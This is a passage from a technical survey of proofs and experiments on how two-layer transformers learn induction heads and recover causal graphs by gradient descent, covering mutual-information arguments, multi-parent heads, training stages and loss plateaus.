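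Each position can therefore lower the loss by moving its attention to the $j$ with the largest $g_{ij}$. The first layer's training depends on the second layer through the factor $\beta_0$. If $\beta_0$ were zero, the first layer would have no gradient, and if it were negative, the first layer would learn to avoid the parent.

When $j$ is the parent, the joint probability $P(s_j = s, s_i = s')$ is $\mu(s)\pi(s' \mid s)$, which gives

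$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}\right] - 1 .$$

This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, given $\pi$. Mutual information measures how far two random quantities are from being independent. The chi-squared version for quantities $Y$ and $Z$ is

$$I(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z}\frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)P(z)} - 1 .$$

For other earlier positions in the same tree, $g_{ij}$ is not itself a mutual information, but the inequality $2uv \le u^2 + v^2$ gives the bound

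$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12 I(s_i; s_{p(i)}) + \tfrac12 I(s_i; s_j).$$

Nichani and colleagues then apply the data processing inequality. If $W$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, $W$ cannot carry more information about $Z$ than $Y$ does. In a tree, every path from position $i$ to an earlier position goes through $i$'s parent, because $i$'s descendants all come later. The second term is therefore smaller than the first, and $g_{ij}$ is smaller than $g_{i,p(i)}$. Positions in separate trees are independent given $\pi$, so their $g_{ij}$ is zero.

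This argument does not cover $j = i$, because no token carries more information about $s_i$ than $s_i$ itself. For that case the formula gives

$$g_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_s \pi(s \mid s)\right] - 1 ,$$

which depends on how often tokens repeat. It is zero under one of the theorem's assumptions, which all involve a constant $\gamma > 0$:

- Every transition probability is greater than $\gamma/S$. Each further step along the tree then loses a minimum share of the information.
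- The rows of $\pi$ differ from $\mu$, with squared distances that add up to at least $\gamma^2/S$. If they did not differ, all tokens would be independent and there would be no graph to find.
- Relabelling the tokens does not change the prior over $\pi$.
- The average of $\pi$ over the prior has $1/S$ in every entry (the constant-mean assumption). This makes $g_{ii}$ zero.
- At least a share $\gamma$ of all positions have a parent.

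Together, these conditions put $g_{i,p(i)}$ at least $\gamma^3/(2S)$ above every other $g_{ij}$.

Because of the softmax, the attention score for position $j$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$a_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \sum_m a_{im}\, g_{im}\right).$$

All the weights in a row start equal, so the parent's score grows fastest from the first step. Its share of the attention then grows, which keeps its score the highest. By the end of stage 1, the attention on the parent is at least $1 - O(1/T)$. For roots, every $g_{ij}$ is zero, and most roots still attend almost equally to all available positions.

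### A two-state example

One example is a two-state chain in which each token differs from the one before it with probability $q$ and repeats it with probability $1-q$. In half of the sequences $q = 0.1$, so tokens tend to repeat, and in the other half $q = 0.9$, so they tend to alternate. Both states are equally common, and the average transition matrix has 1/2 in every entry, as the constant-mean assumption requires.

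Write $\lambda = 1 - 2q$, which is 0.8 or −0.8. For a token $k$ places back, the formula for $g$ reduces to the average of $\lambda^{k+1}$:

| Places back | $g$ if $q = 0.1$ | $g$ if $q = 0.9$ | Average $g$ | Mutual information given $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
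| 4 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The parent scores highest. The token two places back carries a lot of information, but treating it as the parent helps in the repeating sequences and hurts equally in the alternating ones. The closest competitor is the token three places back, which scores 0.23 lower than the parent. The general theorem guarantees a gap of only about 0.002 in this example, where $\gamma$ is just under 0.2.

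At position 6, all six weights start at 1/6 and the average of $g$ is 0.22. The scores of the positions one, three and five places back rise at rates proportional to 0.42, 0.19 and 0.04, while the others fall. The average increases as attention moves to the parent. Once it passes 0.41, the score of the position three places back also starts to fall.

If all sequences had $q = 0.1$, the token itself would score 0.8, higher than the parent, and each position would learn to attend to itself. The model could still predict correctly, because the second layer would attend more to earlier copies of the last token. If it gave each copy nine times the attention of any other token, the model would give a repeat its correct probability of 0.9. The constant-mean assumption rules out this shortcut, though it is stricter than the example requires. If a share $w$ of the sequences had $q = 0.1$, the token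 itself would score $0.8(2w-1)$, and the parent would still score higher as long as $w$ was below 0.9.

### The link to the Chow-Liu algorithm

The Chow-Liu algorithm, published in 1968, finds the tree that best describes the dependencies among a set of variables. It computes the mutual information for every pair and picks the tree whose links have the largest total mutual information. If the order of the variables is known, the algorithm links each variable to the earlier one with which it shares the most information. Nichani and colleagues show that stage 1 behaves like this special case, with mutual information computed given $\pi$. A position that shares no information with any earlier one is a root.

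The condition "given $\pi$" matters because pooling all the sequences can hide the dependence between neighbouring tokens. In the two-state example, neighbouring tokens in the pooled data are equal exactly half of the time, so they would look independent. Tokens two places apart are equal 82% of the time in both kinds of sequence, so Chow-Liu applied to the pooled data would link each token to the one two places back. Gradient descent avoids this mistake because the last token and its successor come from the same transition matrix as the rest of their sequence. The loss therefore falls when the first layer retrieves tokens that help to predict this particular chain.

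*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) notes that earlier work on trees implicitly used a mutual-information objective of this kind. That is fair, although the gradient equals the mutual information only at the parent. Two places back, for example, the mutual information is 0.41 but the gradient term is zero.

### The second stage and the two theorems

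Once the first layer retrieves the parents' tokens, the second layer only has to match them more sharply. Because the prior treats all tokens alike, $A^{(2)}$ keeps the form of a multiple of the identity, plus a constant that the softmax ignores. Stage 2 therefore trains a single number, $\beta$. A position gets $e^\beta$ times as much attention if its parent's token equals the last token. Nichani and colleagues show that increasing $\beta$ lowers the loss at a rate close to another measure of statistical dependence. This measure is positive, so $\beta$ keeps growing. Their proof stops the training when $e^\beta$ reaches roughly $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$, beyond which they can no longer control the error terms.

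Here $T_{\text{eff}}$, the effective sequence length, is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves (positions with no children) in any one tree. A Markov chain and a sequence of pairs have one leaf per tree, so $T_{\text{eff}} = T$. If position 1 were the parent of all the others except the last, $T_{\text{eff}}$ would be close to 1 and the theorem would give no useful guarantee. No model could do well in that case, because all the tokens would come from a single row of $\pi$ and would contain no information about the other rows.

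The main theorem states that if $T_{\text{eff}}$ is larger than some polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$, then for suitable learning rates and training times,

$$L(\hat\theta) - L^* \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{i,p(i)} \ge 1 - O\!\left(\frac1T\right)$$

for every position $i$ that has a parent. $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\lesssim$ leaves out factors that depend only on $\gamma$ and $S$. $L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows $\pi$, which is 0.325 nats in the two-state example, compared with 0.693 for the unigram solution.

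A second theorem covers transition matrices unlike those in training. For any matrix whose entries are all at least $\gamma/S$, with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence, every predicted probability differs from the true one by at most the same order of error, $\log T / T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}$. A model trained only on switching probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore also make accurate predictions for 0.3, given a long enough sequence. This is good evidence that the model has learned a procedure rather than memorized matrices. The new sequences must have the same graph as the training sequences, though, because the first layer's weights store that graph.

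The theorem establishes that the loss approaches the optimum as sequences get longer, but its bounds are much too loose to predict how well a model does at a realistic length. The proof ends with an exponent of $\gamma/24$, which is about 1/120 in the two-state example. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound would take a sequence about $10^{36}$ times as long. The limit on $\beta$ is similarly weak. For a sequence of a million tokens, $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$ is about 3.2. If matching positions got only 3.2 times the attention of the others, the model would estimate a true probability of 0.9 as about 0.71. This calculation leaves out the constants and logarithms in the limit.

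### Experiments on trained transformers

Nichani and colleagues trained the full disentangled transformer on sequences of length 20 with 10 possible tokens, for $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps. They started all the weights at zero and trained them at the same time, so the model had to learn copying as well as matching. They did this for a Markov chain, the graph of pairs and a random graph. For each graph, the position block of the first layer converged to the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever position $j$ is the parent of position $i$ and a 0 everywhere else. The other first-layer weights stayed small.

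They then trained on 20 random graphs with three possible tokens. Each position was a root with probability 1/2 and otherwise had a random earlier position as its parent. A position's attention on its parent averaged 0.837 across the graphs, with a standard deviation of 0.054 between graphs. Equal attention to all available positions would give about 0.14. The first layer therefore identified the parents reliably, but about a sixth of its attention still went to other positions.

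A more standard transformer gave similar results. It added its heads' outputs to one residual stream of 30 dimensions, used fixed random vectors for tokens and positions, and had a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers. Its average first-layer attention was again close to the adjacency matrix. On the random graph, however, roots attended to the first token, whereas the theory predicts equal attention to all positions.

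These experiments go well beyond the theorem's assumptions. Those with a vocabulary of 10 tokens drew each row of $\pi$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which puts most of the probability on a few tokens. About half of all transitions then have a probability below 0.001, so $\gamma$ would have to be tiny to satisfy the first assumption. Sequences of 20 tokens are also far too short for the theorem to guarantee anything. The first layer still found the graph, which suggests that the mutual-information argument applies under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

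### How far the theorem reaches

Training in stages removes the hardest part of the problem, which is that each layer's gradient depends on the state of the other. During stage 1, the second layer stays fixed, with a weak preference for matches that already has the right sign. In the experiments, the model found the solution even when both layers started from zero, so the separate stages simplify the proof but aren't necessary for training, at least in small models. However, we cannot tell from the theorem which layer would learn first if both could change.

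The stages also produce a plateau. In the two-state example, a perfect first layer lowers the loss by only about $0.32\,\beta_0$ while the second layer is still at its starting value. The proof requires $\beta_0$ to be at most of order $T_{\text{eff}}^{-3/2}$. With a length of 1,000 and $\beta_0 = 1000^{-3/2}$, stage 1 reduces the loss by about 0.00001 nats, and almost all of the possible improvement of 0.37 must come in stage 2. A model can learn the complete graph with no visible progress in its loss. This does not explain the plateaus of ordinary training, because the schedule here deliberately delays training of the second layer.

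The main theorem uses the population loss, which is the exact average over all possible sequences. In an appendix, Nichani and colleagues sketch a version for a finite number of sequences, which must be at least on the order of $T_{\text{eff}}\log T$. They replace stage 2 with a single large step on fresh data, because random variation between sequences breaks the symmetry that reduced $A^{(2)}$ to one number. This version still scores each prediction against the true probabilities in $\pi$, whereas a language model is trained only on the token that actually came next.

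Fixing most of the weights in advance is a more serious limitation. The reduced model can use only positions in the first layer and only tokens in the second, a layout Nichani and colleagues chose after seeing it in trained models. The theorem proves that gradient descent learns the remaining weights correctly once this layout is fixed, but only the experiments show that it also finds the layout. The gradient-descent proof in *What One Cannot, Two Can* also relies on a simplified two-layer transformer.

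The fixed layout includes copying. The factor $X^\top$ passes every attended token straight to the output, so the first layer gets a useful gradient from the first step. If the value and output weights started out random, attending to the right token would not reliably raise its probability, and the argument about $g_{ij}$ would fail. We need theories in which copying has to be learned to determine whether it is learned before or after matching, and how much learning it delays the circuit.

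The first layer also has separate weights for every position, so learning that position 5 should attend to position 4 doesn't help position 6 attend to position 5. A model trained on sequences of length 20 has no weights for position 21. For a Markov chain, the trained layer behaves like a previous-token head, but it has learned to attend one step back separately for each position.

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) criticise existing work on Markov chains for assuming a fixed causal structure. Natural language doesn't have one, since the relevant earlier word is not always at the same distance. The first layer of the reduced model could not adapt to a graph that changed between sequences, because its attention does not depend on the tokens.

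The graph may also be harder to find in larger models, even if they have learned it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compared ways of reading the learned structure from trained transformers. Attention scores were fairly accurate in one-layer models but revealed little in deep ones, where each layer mixes information from many positions. The close match between attention and the adjacency matrix may therefore be specific to shallow models.

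Finally, the proof requires each position to have at most one parent. For several parents, Nichani and colleagues give a construction with one first-layer head per parent, and their experiments agree with it. They leave open how gradient descent gets different heads to attend to different parents.

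## Proofs for several parents and higher-order dependence

When a token depends on several earlier ones, the simplest design gives the first layer one attention head for each parent. Gradient descent must then make the heads attend to different positions, although they start out alike. If two heads have the same initial weights and the second layer treats them the same way, they receive the same gradient at every step and never separate. Theorists have avoided this problem by using a single head, by starting each head close to its own target, or by giving each head its own objective. One 2026 analysis studies how heads that start almost identical separate, but in a simpler one-layer model. None of these theorems covers ordinary next-token training of a complete two-layer transformer on higher-order chains.

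### One head for each parent

Nichani and colleagues extend their task so that every position has either no parents or exactly $k$, with separate next-token probabilities for each combination of parent tokens. Their construction uses $k$ heads in the first layer. Head $\ell$ attends from each position to its $\ell$-th parent, counted from the start of the sequence, except at the last position, $T$, where it attends to the $\ell$-th parent of the token to be predicted, at position $T+1$. The second layer compares the parent tokens retrieved at each earlier position with those retrieved at $T$. As in the $k$-head design for Markov chains, attention grows exponentially with the number of matches. If it grows steeply enough, the model averages the tokens at the positions where every parent matches.

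Suppose each token depends on the two before it, and the sequence is A B C A B A A B. The next token's parents are A and B. The same pair occurs before position 3, which holds C, and before position 6, which holds A, so the best simple estimate gives C and A probability 1/2 each. The construction gives C, A and B probability 1/3 each, because the last position also holds the pair A B and so matches itself. This adds one false count, which matters little when a long sequence has many real matches.

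The second layer compares each head's output with the same head's output at other positions. If head 1 retrieved the nearer parent at one position and the farther parent at another, the comparison would fail. The heads must therefore divide the parents in the same way at every position, but any consistent division works equally well. With three parents there are six such divisions, and neither the data nor a symmetric initialization favours one of them.

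This is why Nichani and colleagues could not extend their proof. They would have to show that small random differences between heads grow until each head consistently attends to a different parent. In their experiments, training with one parent succeeded from weights of exactly zero, but with several parents they had to break the symmetry by drawing the initial attention weights at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The heads then learned different parents on all three graphs they show. In two of these, each token depended on the previous two or three tokens. In the third, it depended on the previous token and one about halfway back to the start.

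### A single head, with a proof for first-order chains

The one-head design in *What One Cannot, Two Can* can represent chains of any order, and training it doesn't require separating one head from another. But Ekbote and colleagues prove their gradient-descent theorem only for chains of order 1.

Their reduced model has one trainable number $p_i$ for each distance $i$, and the first layer attends from position $n$ to position $n-i$ with weight

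$$\frac{\exp(p_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{n}\exp(p_j)}.$$

Another number, $a_2$, sets how sharply the second layer's attention favors matches. Since the same $p_1$ applies at every position, the model has to learn to attend one step back only once. For sequences of 20 tokens, the model has 21 trainable numbers, compared with 310 in the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues with a vocabulary of 10.

Training again has two stages, first for the distances and then for $a_2$. Ekbote and colleagues leave out layer normalisation in the first stage and restore it in the second. They set the other weights by hand, including those that copy the attended token to the output, and assume that the feed-forward layer already produces the correct query. They use the main conditions on the transition matrices from Nichani and colleagues. Under these assumptions, if the sequence is long enough, the trained model's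 loss approaches the optimum, with a bound of the same form as the earlier theorem's bound for a single chain.

The assumption about the feed-forward layer is harmless for order 1, where the query is just the current token and a skip connection can supply it. For higher orders, it would remove much of the problem, because that layer has to identify the oldest token and subtract it. The first layer would also have to learn a pattern of weights in powers of 3, whereas the first-order proof only needs one distance to outweigh the others. Ekbote and colleagues add a perturbative analysis of the two-head version for higher orders, but they list the full learning dynamics as an open question.

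### Selecting parents with a feed-forward layer

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove a training result for tokens with several parents. In their task, each token depends on $n$ earlier tokens at fixed distances, and every sequence has its own transition probabilities. The model sees $L$ tokens and predicts the next.

The transformer has three trainable parts. Each first-layer head has a weight for every distance from 1 to $M$, and its attention depends only on distance. Between the attention layers, a feed-forward layer has a number $c_S$ for every set $S$ of at most $D$ heads. The second attention layer has a single number $a$. With three heads, three distances and $D = 2$, there are $9 + 7 + 1 = 17$ trainable numbers. The second attention layer passes attended tokens directly to the output, so the model does not have to learn that step.

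If head 1 retrieves the token one place back, head 2 the token two places back, and so on, the similarity between position $l$ and the position to be predicted is

$$s_l = \sum_S p_S\,\mathbf{1}(\text{the two histories agree at every distance in } S), \qquad p_S = \frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'} c_{S'}^2}.$$

The second layer attends to position $l$ in proportion to $e^{a s_l}$. When one $p_S$ is close to 1 and $a$ is large, the model finds earlier places where the tokens at the distances in $S$ match the current ones, and averages what came next. Chen and colleagues call this a generalised induction head.

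They prove that training selects the set $S^*$ with the largest value of

$$\tilde I(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{e}\frac{\mu(e \mid Z_S)^2}{\mu(e)} - 1\right)\mu(Z_S)\right],$$

where $Z_S$ stands for the tokens at the distances in $S$, $\mu$ gives their long-run probabilities in the current sequence, and $e$ runs over the possible next tokens. The bracket measures how much $Z_S$ reveals about the next token, as in the single-parent proof. The factor $\mu(Z_S)$ is new. It appears because giving slightly more attention to matches on $S$ early in training lowers the loss in proportion to how informative the matches are and how often they occur. Since longer histories recur less often, the factor penalises larger sets.

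This penalty can exclude a true parent. Consider a two-state chain whose next token equals the token two places back with probability 0.9 if the token in between is 0, and with probability 0.7 if it is 1. In half of the sequences, the next token instead differs from the token two places back with those probabilities. All pairs of tokens are equally common, and the values are:

| Distances in $S$ | Information about the next token | Probability of each history | $\tilde I(S)$ |
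|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0.10 |

The model selects distance 2 alone. It assigns probability 0.8 where the correct values are 0.9 and 0.7, which raises the loss from 0.468 to 0.500 nats. A longer context does not help, because $\tilde I$ does not depend on $L$. If the in-between token instead reversed the effect, so that the next token equalled the token two places back 90% of the time after a 0 and 10% of the time after a 1, distance 2 alone would carry no information. The pair would score 0.16, and the model would select both parents.

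Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may select only some of the parents, or informative tokens that are not parents. They identify two cases in which it recovers the parents exactly, both of which assume that all histories of a given length are equally common. In the first, each token has one parent. In the second, the number of parents is known in advance and the feed-forward layer considers only sets of that size.

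### Three stages and three rates

Chen and colleagues train one part of the model at a time, using gradient flow on the exact average loss:

| Stage | Trainable weights | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c_S$ in the feed-forward layer | $p_{S^*}$ approaches 1 | The remaining error falls exponentially |
| 2 | Distance weights of the first-layer heads | Each selected head concentrates on its own distance | The remaining error falls polynomially, roughly as $1/t$ |
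| 3 | $a$ in the second attention layer | The preference for matches sharpens | $a$ grows quickly at first, then logarithmically |

In stage 1, each $c_S^2$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so a constant advantage for $S^*$ compounds exponentially. In stage 2, progress slows as a head approaches its target, because the gradient through the softmax shrinks along with the attention still on other distances. Stage 3 slows even more. The attention on non-matching positions is of order $e^{-a}$, so the benefit of further increasing $a$ shrinks exponentially.

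Stage 1 takes time proportional to $\log L$, and stage 2 takes time proportional to $L$. Both times depend in the same way on the initial $a$ and on the gap between $S^*$ and the next-best set. Stage 3 continues until $a$ reaches $(\log L)/8$. The predictions then differ from those of the generalised induction head by at most order $L^{-1/8}$. The theorem requires long sequences, chains that quickly become nearly independent of their starting state, and transition probabilities that all exceed some positive constant.

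The condition on the initial weights is more restrictive. Head $h$ must favour distance $h$ by an amount that depends on the number of heads and the gap between the best sets. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry, but for three heads and three distances their formula requires each head to start with at least 98.9% of its attention on its assigned distance. Their experiment starts at about 91%. The theorem therefore shows how training selects among heads that already favour different distances, but not how similar heads come to differ.

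Chen and colleagues expect the same order of events when all weights train together, because the rates are so different. Their test supports this only in part. They used sequences of 100 tokens from a three-state chain in which each token's parents were one and two places back, and they also trained the first layer's query, key and value matrices. The feed-forward layer first favoured the wrong pair, distances 2 and 3. Later the correct pair became dominant and the loss dropped sharply, but that pair's share levelled off at about 0.6, with about 0.2 each for two other sets. The query and key matrices ended close to zero and the value matrix close to a multiple of the identity, which supports leaving them out of the reduced model.

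The feed-forward layer is also unusual because its outputs are products of entries from different heads, which lets it test whether several tokens match at once. A standard feed-forward layer could approximate these products, but Chen and colleagues leave training such a layer as an open problem.

### A separate objective for each head

*Unveiling Induction Heads* assumes that the parents always lie at the same distances. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) lets each position have its own set of $K$ parents anywhere earlier in the sequence, and a one-layer transformer with $K$ heads has to find them.

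Rewarding every head for attending to positions that share a lot of information with the current one makes all heads move to the single most informative position. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse and observed it in experiments with two versions of mutual information.

Their remedy uses the marginal transition kernel $\pi^\ell(s' \mid s)$, which is the probability of a token $s'$ when its $\ell$-th parent is $s$, averaged over the other parents. Kernel-guided mutual information, in the version with the strongest theorem, is

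$$\tilde I^{\,\ell}(s_i; s_j) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} P(s_j = s)\,\pi^\ell(s' \mid s)\,\log\frac{P(s_i = s', s_j = s)}{P(s_i = s')\,P(s_j = s)}\right].$$

The sum here weights each logarithm by how often the two tokens would occur together if $j$ were the $\ell$-th parent of $i$, whereas ordinary mutual information uses how often they actually occur together. If token frequencies are the same at all positions, the sum is largest when the hypothetical and actual distributions agree, which they do when $j$ is the true $\ell$-th parent.

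Suppose a token in a two-state sequence equals its parent P 80% of the time and its parent Q 65% of the time, with both states equally common. The scores are:

| Measure | Attending to P | Attending to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | 0.193 | 0.046 |
| Guided by the kernel for P | 0.193 | 0.139 |
| Guided by the kernel for Q | −0.015 | 0.046 |

Under ordinary mutual information both heads choose P. With a kernel for each head, one chooses P and the other Q.

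Cheng and colleagues maximise the sum of these scores, each multiplied by its head's attention. They prove that gradient ascent from zero weights puts almost all of each head's attention on its own parent. The number of steps needed grows at most polynomially, with a term of order $KT^2\log T/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between a head's best and second-best positions. The heads can start with identical weights because their objectives differ.

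This objective differs greatly from next-token loss. The model never predicts a token, and its value matrix outputs attention patterns regardless of the tokens. The scores must also be computed before training, which requires the transition kernel for each parent, even though training is meant to find the parents. The theorem assumes accurate estimates. Cheng and colleagues describe an estimator for a chi-squared version of the measure, but they show only by experiment that the best-scoring positions under that version are the parents. In their experiment with the version above, they used the exact values. Anyone who has these values can recover the graph by picking the highest score for each head and position, without training a transformer. The result identifies a signal that would keep heads from learning the same parent, but it gives no reason to think that next-token training supplies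 that signal.

### Heads that compete before they specialise

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, study heads that start almost alike and share an ordinary prediction loss. Their chain draws each token from

$$x_t \sim \operatorname{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{h} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \alpha_i\, x_{t-i}\right).$$

Each $I(k)$ is a group of distances. The inner sum averages the tokens at those distances, and the matrix $A_k$ turns the average into scores for the next token. A larger matrix gives its group more influence. Unlike in the preceding tasks, the matrices are the same for every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. This is in-weights learning, and one attention layer is enough for this task.

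In the main experiment, three heads had to cover three groups of distances (1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12), with the nearest group the most influential. Attention was uniform at the start, but by step 60 all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300 one head had moved to distances 5 to 8 while the others stayed, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative. When a head leaves the shared pattern, the others compensate for its lost contribution.

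As the heads learned to attend to each group, they also learned the corresponding $A_k$. Yüksel and colleagues compared the model with transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. During training, the model's predictions came close to those of each restricted transformer in turn, which would not happen if it learned where to attend long before it learned the corresponding $A_k$.

They then removed layer normalisation and residual connections and merged each head's query and key matrices, which had little effect on the stages. In this smaller model they could vary the initial differences between heads. Smaller random initial weights slowed learning. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and the model learned only the most influential group. When all groups had equal influence, random differences decided which one came first, and the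 other two then appeared together. Small training sets also reduced the number of stages. A model trained on 600 samples gave very little attention to the least influential group.

The theory covers a simplified regression problem with independent inputs, in which each group contains a single position. Yüksel and colleagues give sufficient conditions for almost identical heads to converge together to the dominant pattern. They also analyse how one head can then switch to another pattern while the rest compensate. This addresses the symmetry problem more directly than the other proofs, but the model has no second layer and the task doesn't require matching tokens. The analysis therefore doesn't establish how heads separate inside an induction circuit, where the benefit of retrieving a parent depends on how the second layer uses it.

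### When the relevant distance changes between sequences

All these proofs assume that the pattern of dependence is the same in every sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues instead keep the transition matrix fixed and vary the lag, which is the distance from each token to its parent, across sequences. The model can store the matrix in its weights but has to infer the lag from the context. A selective induction head identifies the lag and then retrieves the token at that distance. They construct such a circuit with three layers and find that trained transformers learn to select the lag.

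For example, suppose each token repeats its parent with probability 0.9, the lag is either 1 or 2, and the context is A B A B A A A B. From position 3 onwards, four of the six tokens match the token two places back and two match the token one place back. Each extra match makes a lag nine times as likely, so lag 2 is 81 times as likely as lag 1. The parent of the next token is probably the A at position 7, and the next token is A with probability 0.89, whereas a head that always attended one step back would predict B.

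In a latent mixture, the lag can change at every token. Each token chooses lag $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, and these probabilities remain the same throughout the sequence, so the model has to estimate them. Mirror descent is a variant of gradient descent suited to quantities that must be positive and sum to 1. Starting from equal probabilities for $K$ lags, one step gives

$$\lambda_k \propto \exp\left(\eta \sum_t \frac{\pi(x_t \mid x_{t-k})}{\frac1K\sum_m \pi(x_t \mid x_{t-m})}\right),$$

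where $\eta$ is the step size. A lag gains weight when it predicts the observed tokens better than the average lag does. For the same eight tokens and $\eta = 1/6$, lag 2 receives a weight of 0.63 and A a probability of 0.60. The estimate is more cautious than before because some tokens may have used lag 1 and others lag 2. The final normalisation is a softmax over scores, which is an operation that attention already performs. A transformer could therefore carry out such a step in a forward pass, without changing its weights.

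### Comparison of the training results

| Source | Data | Trainable weights | Training schedule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, several parents | Fixed graph with $k$ parents, new transition probabilities in each sequence | Two-layer disentangled transformer | All weights together, from small random values | Explicit weights that solve the task; experiments but no proof for training |
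| Ekbote and colleagues | First-order chains, new matrix in each sequence | One number per distance and one for the second layer | Two stages | Loss approaches the optimum as sequences get longer |
| Chen and colleagues | Parents at fixed distances, new transition probabilities in each sequence | Distance weights of each head, set weights and one number for the second layer | Three stages, with each head already close to its own distance | Convergence to a generalised induction head, which may omit true parents |
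| Cheng and colleagues | Fixed graph with $K$ parents | One position matrix per head, in one layer | All heads together, from zero, on precomputed scores | Recovery of every parent, given accurate scores |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Independent inputs and a linear target | Attention and value matrices, in one layer | All weights together, from almost identical heads | Sufficient conditions for learning the patterns in stages |

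## Theories of when each part of the circuit is learned

The proofs for two-layer transformers described so far fix the copying weights in advance, and most train the layers in a chosen order. They therefore cannot explain which part of an induction circuit forms first when every part can change, or why the loss often stays flat for a long time before it does. A very simple model explains the delay. The order depends on how much each part can contribute while the others are still untrained.

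### Why parts that are useless alone cause a plateau

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, extended a toy model by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) from two interacting parts to three. Each part is a vector, and the product of all three has to match a fixed target. If every vector has a single entry and the target is 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1 - abc)^2 .$$

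The factors $a$, $b$ and $c$ could stand for the previous-token head, matching and copying, where 0 means a part is missing and 1 means it is fully learned. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc\,(1-abc)$. If all three start at 0.01, that rate is only about 0.0001, because increasing $a$ barely reduces the loss while $b$ and $c$ are small.

When $k$ factors start at the same value $x$ and the others are already 1, gradient flow gives $\dot x = x^{k-1}(1-x^k)$. Starting from 0.01, the model takes off after the following times:

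| Factors still to learn | Initial rate of change | Time until the product reaches 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 99 |

A single factor improves immediately, and its loss falls smoothly. Two factors grow exponentially at first, so they take about 5 time units. Three factors follow $x \approx 1/(100-t)$ and take about 100. At time 50, each of the three has only doubled, to 0.02. At time 95, each is at 0.2, and the loss has fallen only from 0.500 to 0.492. By time 100, the loss is about 0.005.

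The plateau comes from a saddle point at zero, where every gradient vanishes although the loss is far from its minimum. The plateau's length depends on the starting values. Halving them to 0.005 doubles the length for three factors but adds only 0.7 units of time for two. Supplying one finished part shortens the plateau from about 100 units to 5. Singh and colleagues later saw a similar speed-up when they held parts of a real induction circuit fixed.

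These times assume plain gradient descent with tiny steps. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient doesn't necessarily produce a tiny step. The model also treats its factors alike, so it cannot predict which part of a transformer is learned first. In a real transformer, some parts are more useful alone than others. An attention layer with untrained queries and keys still returns the average of the context, and the transformer can start learning to copy from that average.

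### Weights as associative memories

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied a task that rewards both memorised associations and induction. Their sequences follow the character statistics of a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 characters, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character, which is drawn afresh for every sequence. If the trigger is "a" and its output is "k", every "a" in that sequence is followed by "k". A model can store the ordinary transitions in its weights, but it has to find the output characters in the context.

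A two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers correctly predicted more than 99% of output characters after their first appearance when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

To explain how the two-layer model learns, Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

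Each term is an outer product, a matrix that turns the input $u_i$ into the output $v_j$. If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ gives only the outputs paired with $u_i$, each scaled by $\alpha_{ij}$. Random vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles when they have many dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about 0.09 in magnitude.

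Gradient descent builds such matrices by itself. For a single matrix that predicts the next token from the current token $z$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\big(\hat p(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\right],$$

where $w_E(z)$ is the input vector for $z$, $w_U(k)$ is the output vector for token $k$, and $\hat p$ and $p$ are the predicted and true probabilities. Each step therefore strengthens the pairs that the model underestimates and weakens those it overestimates. This explains why the ordinary transitions, which Bietti and colleagues call global bigrams, come early. One feed-forward matrix can store them all, so they resemble the single factor in the toy model.

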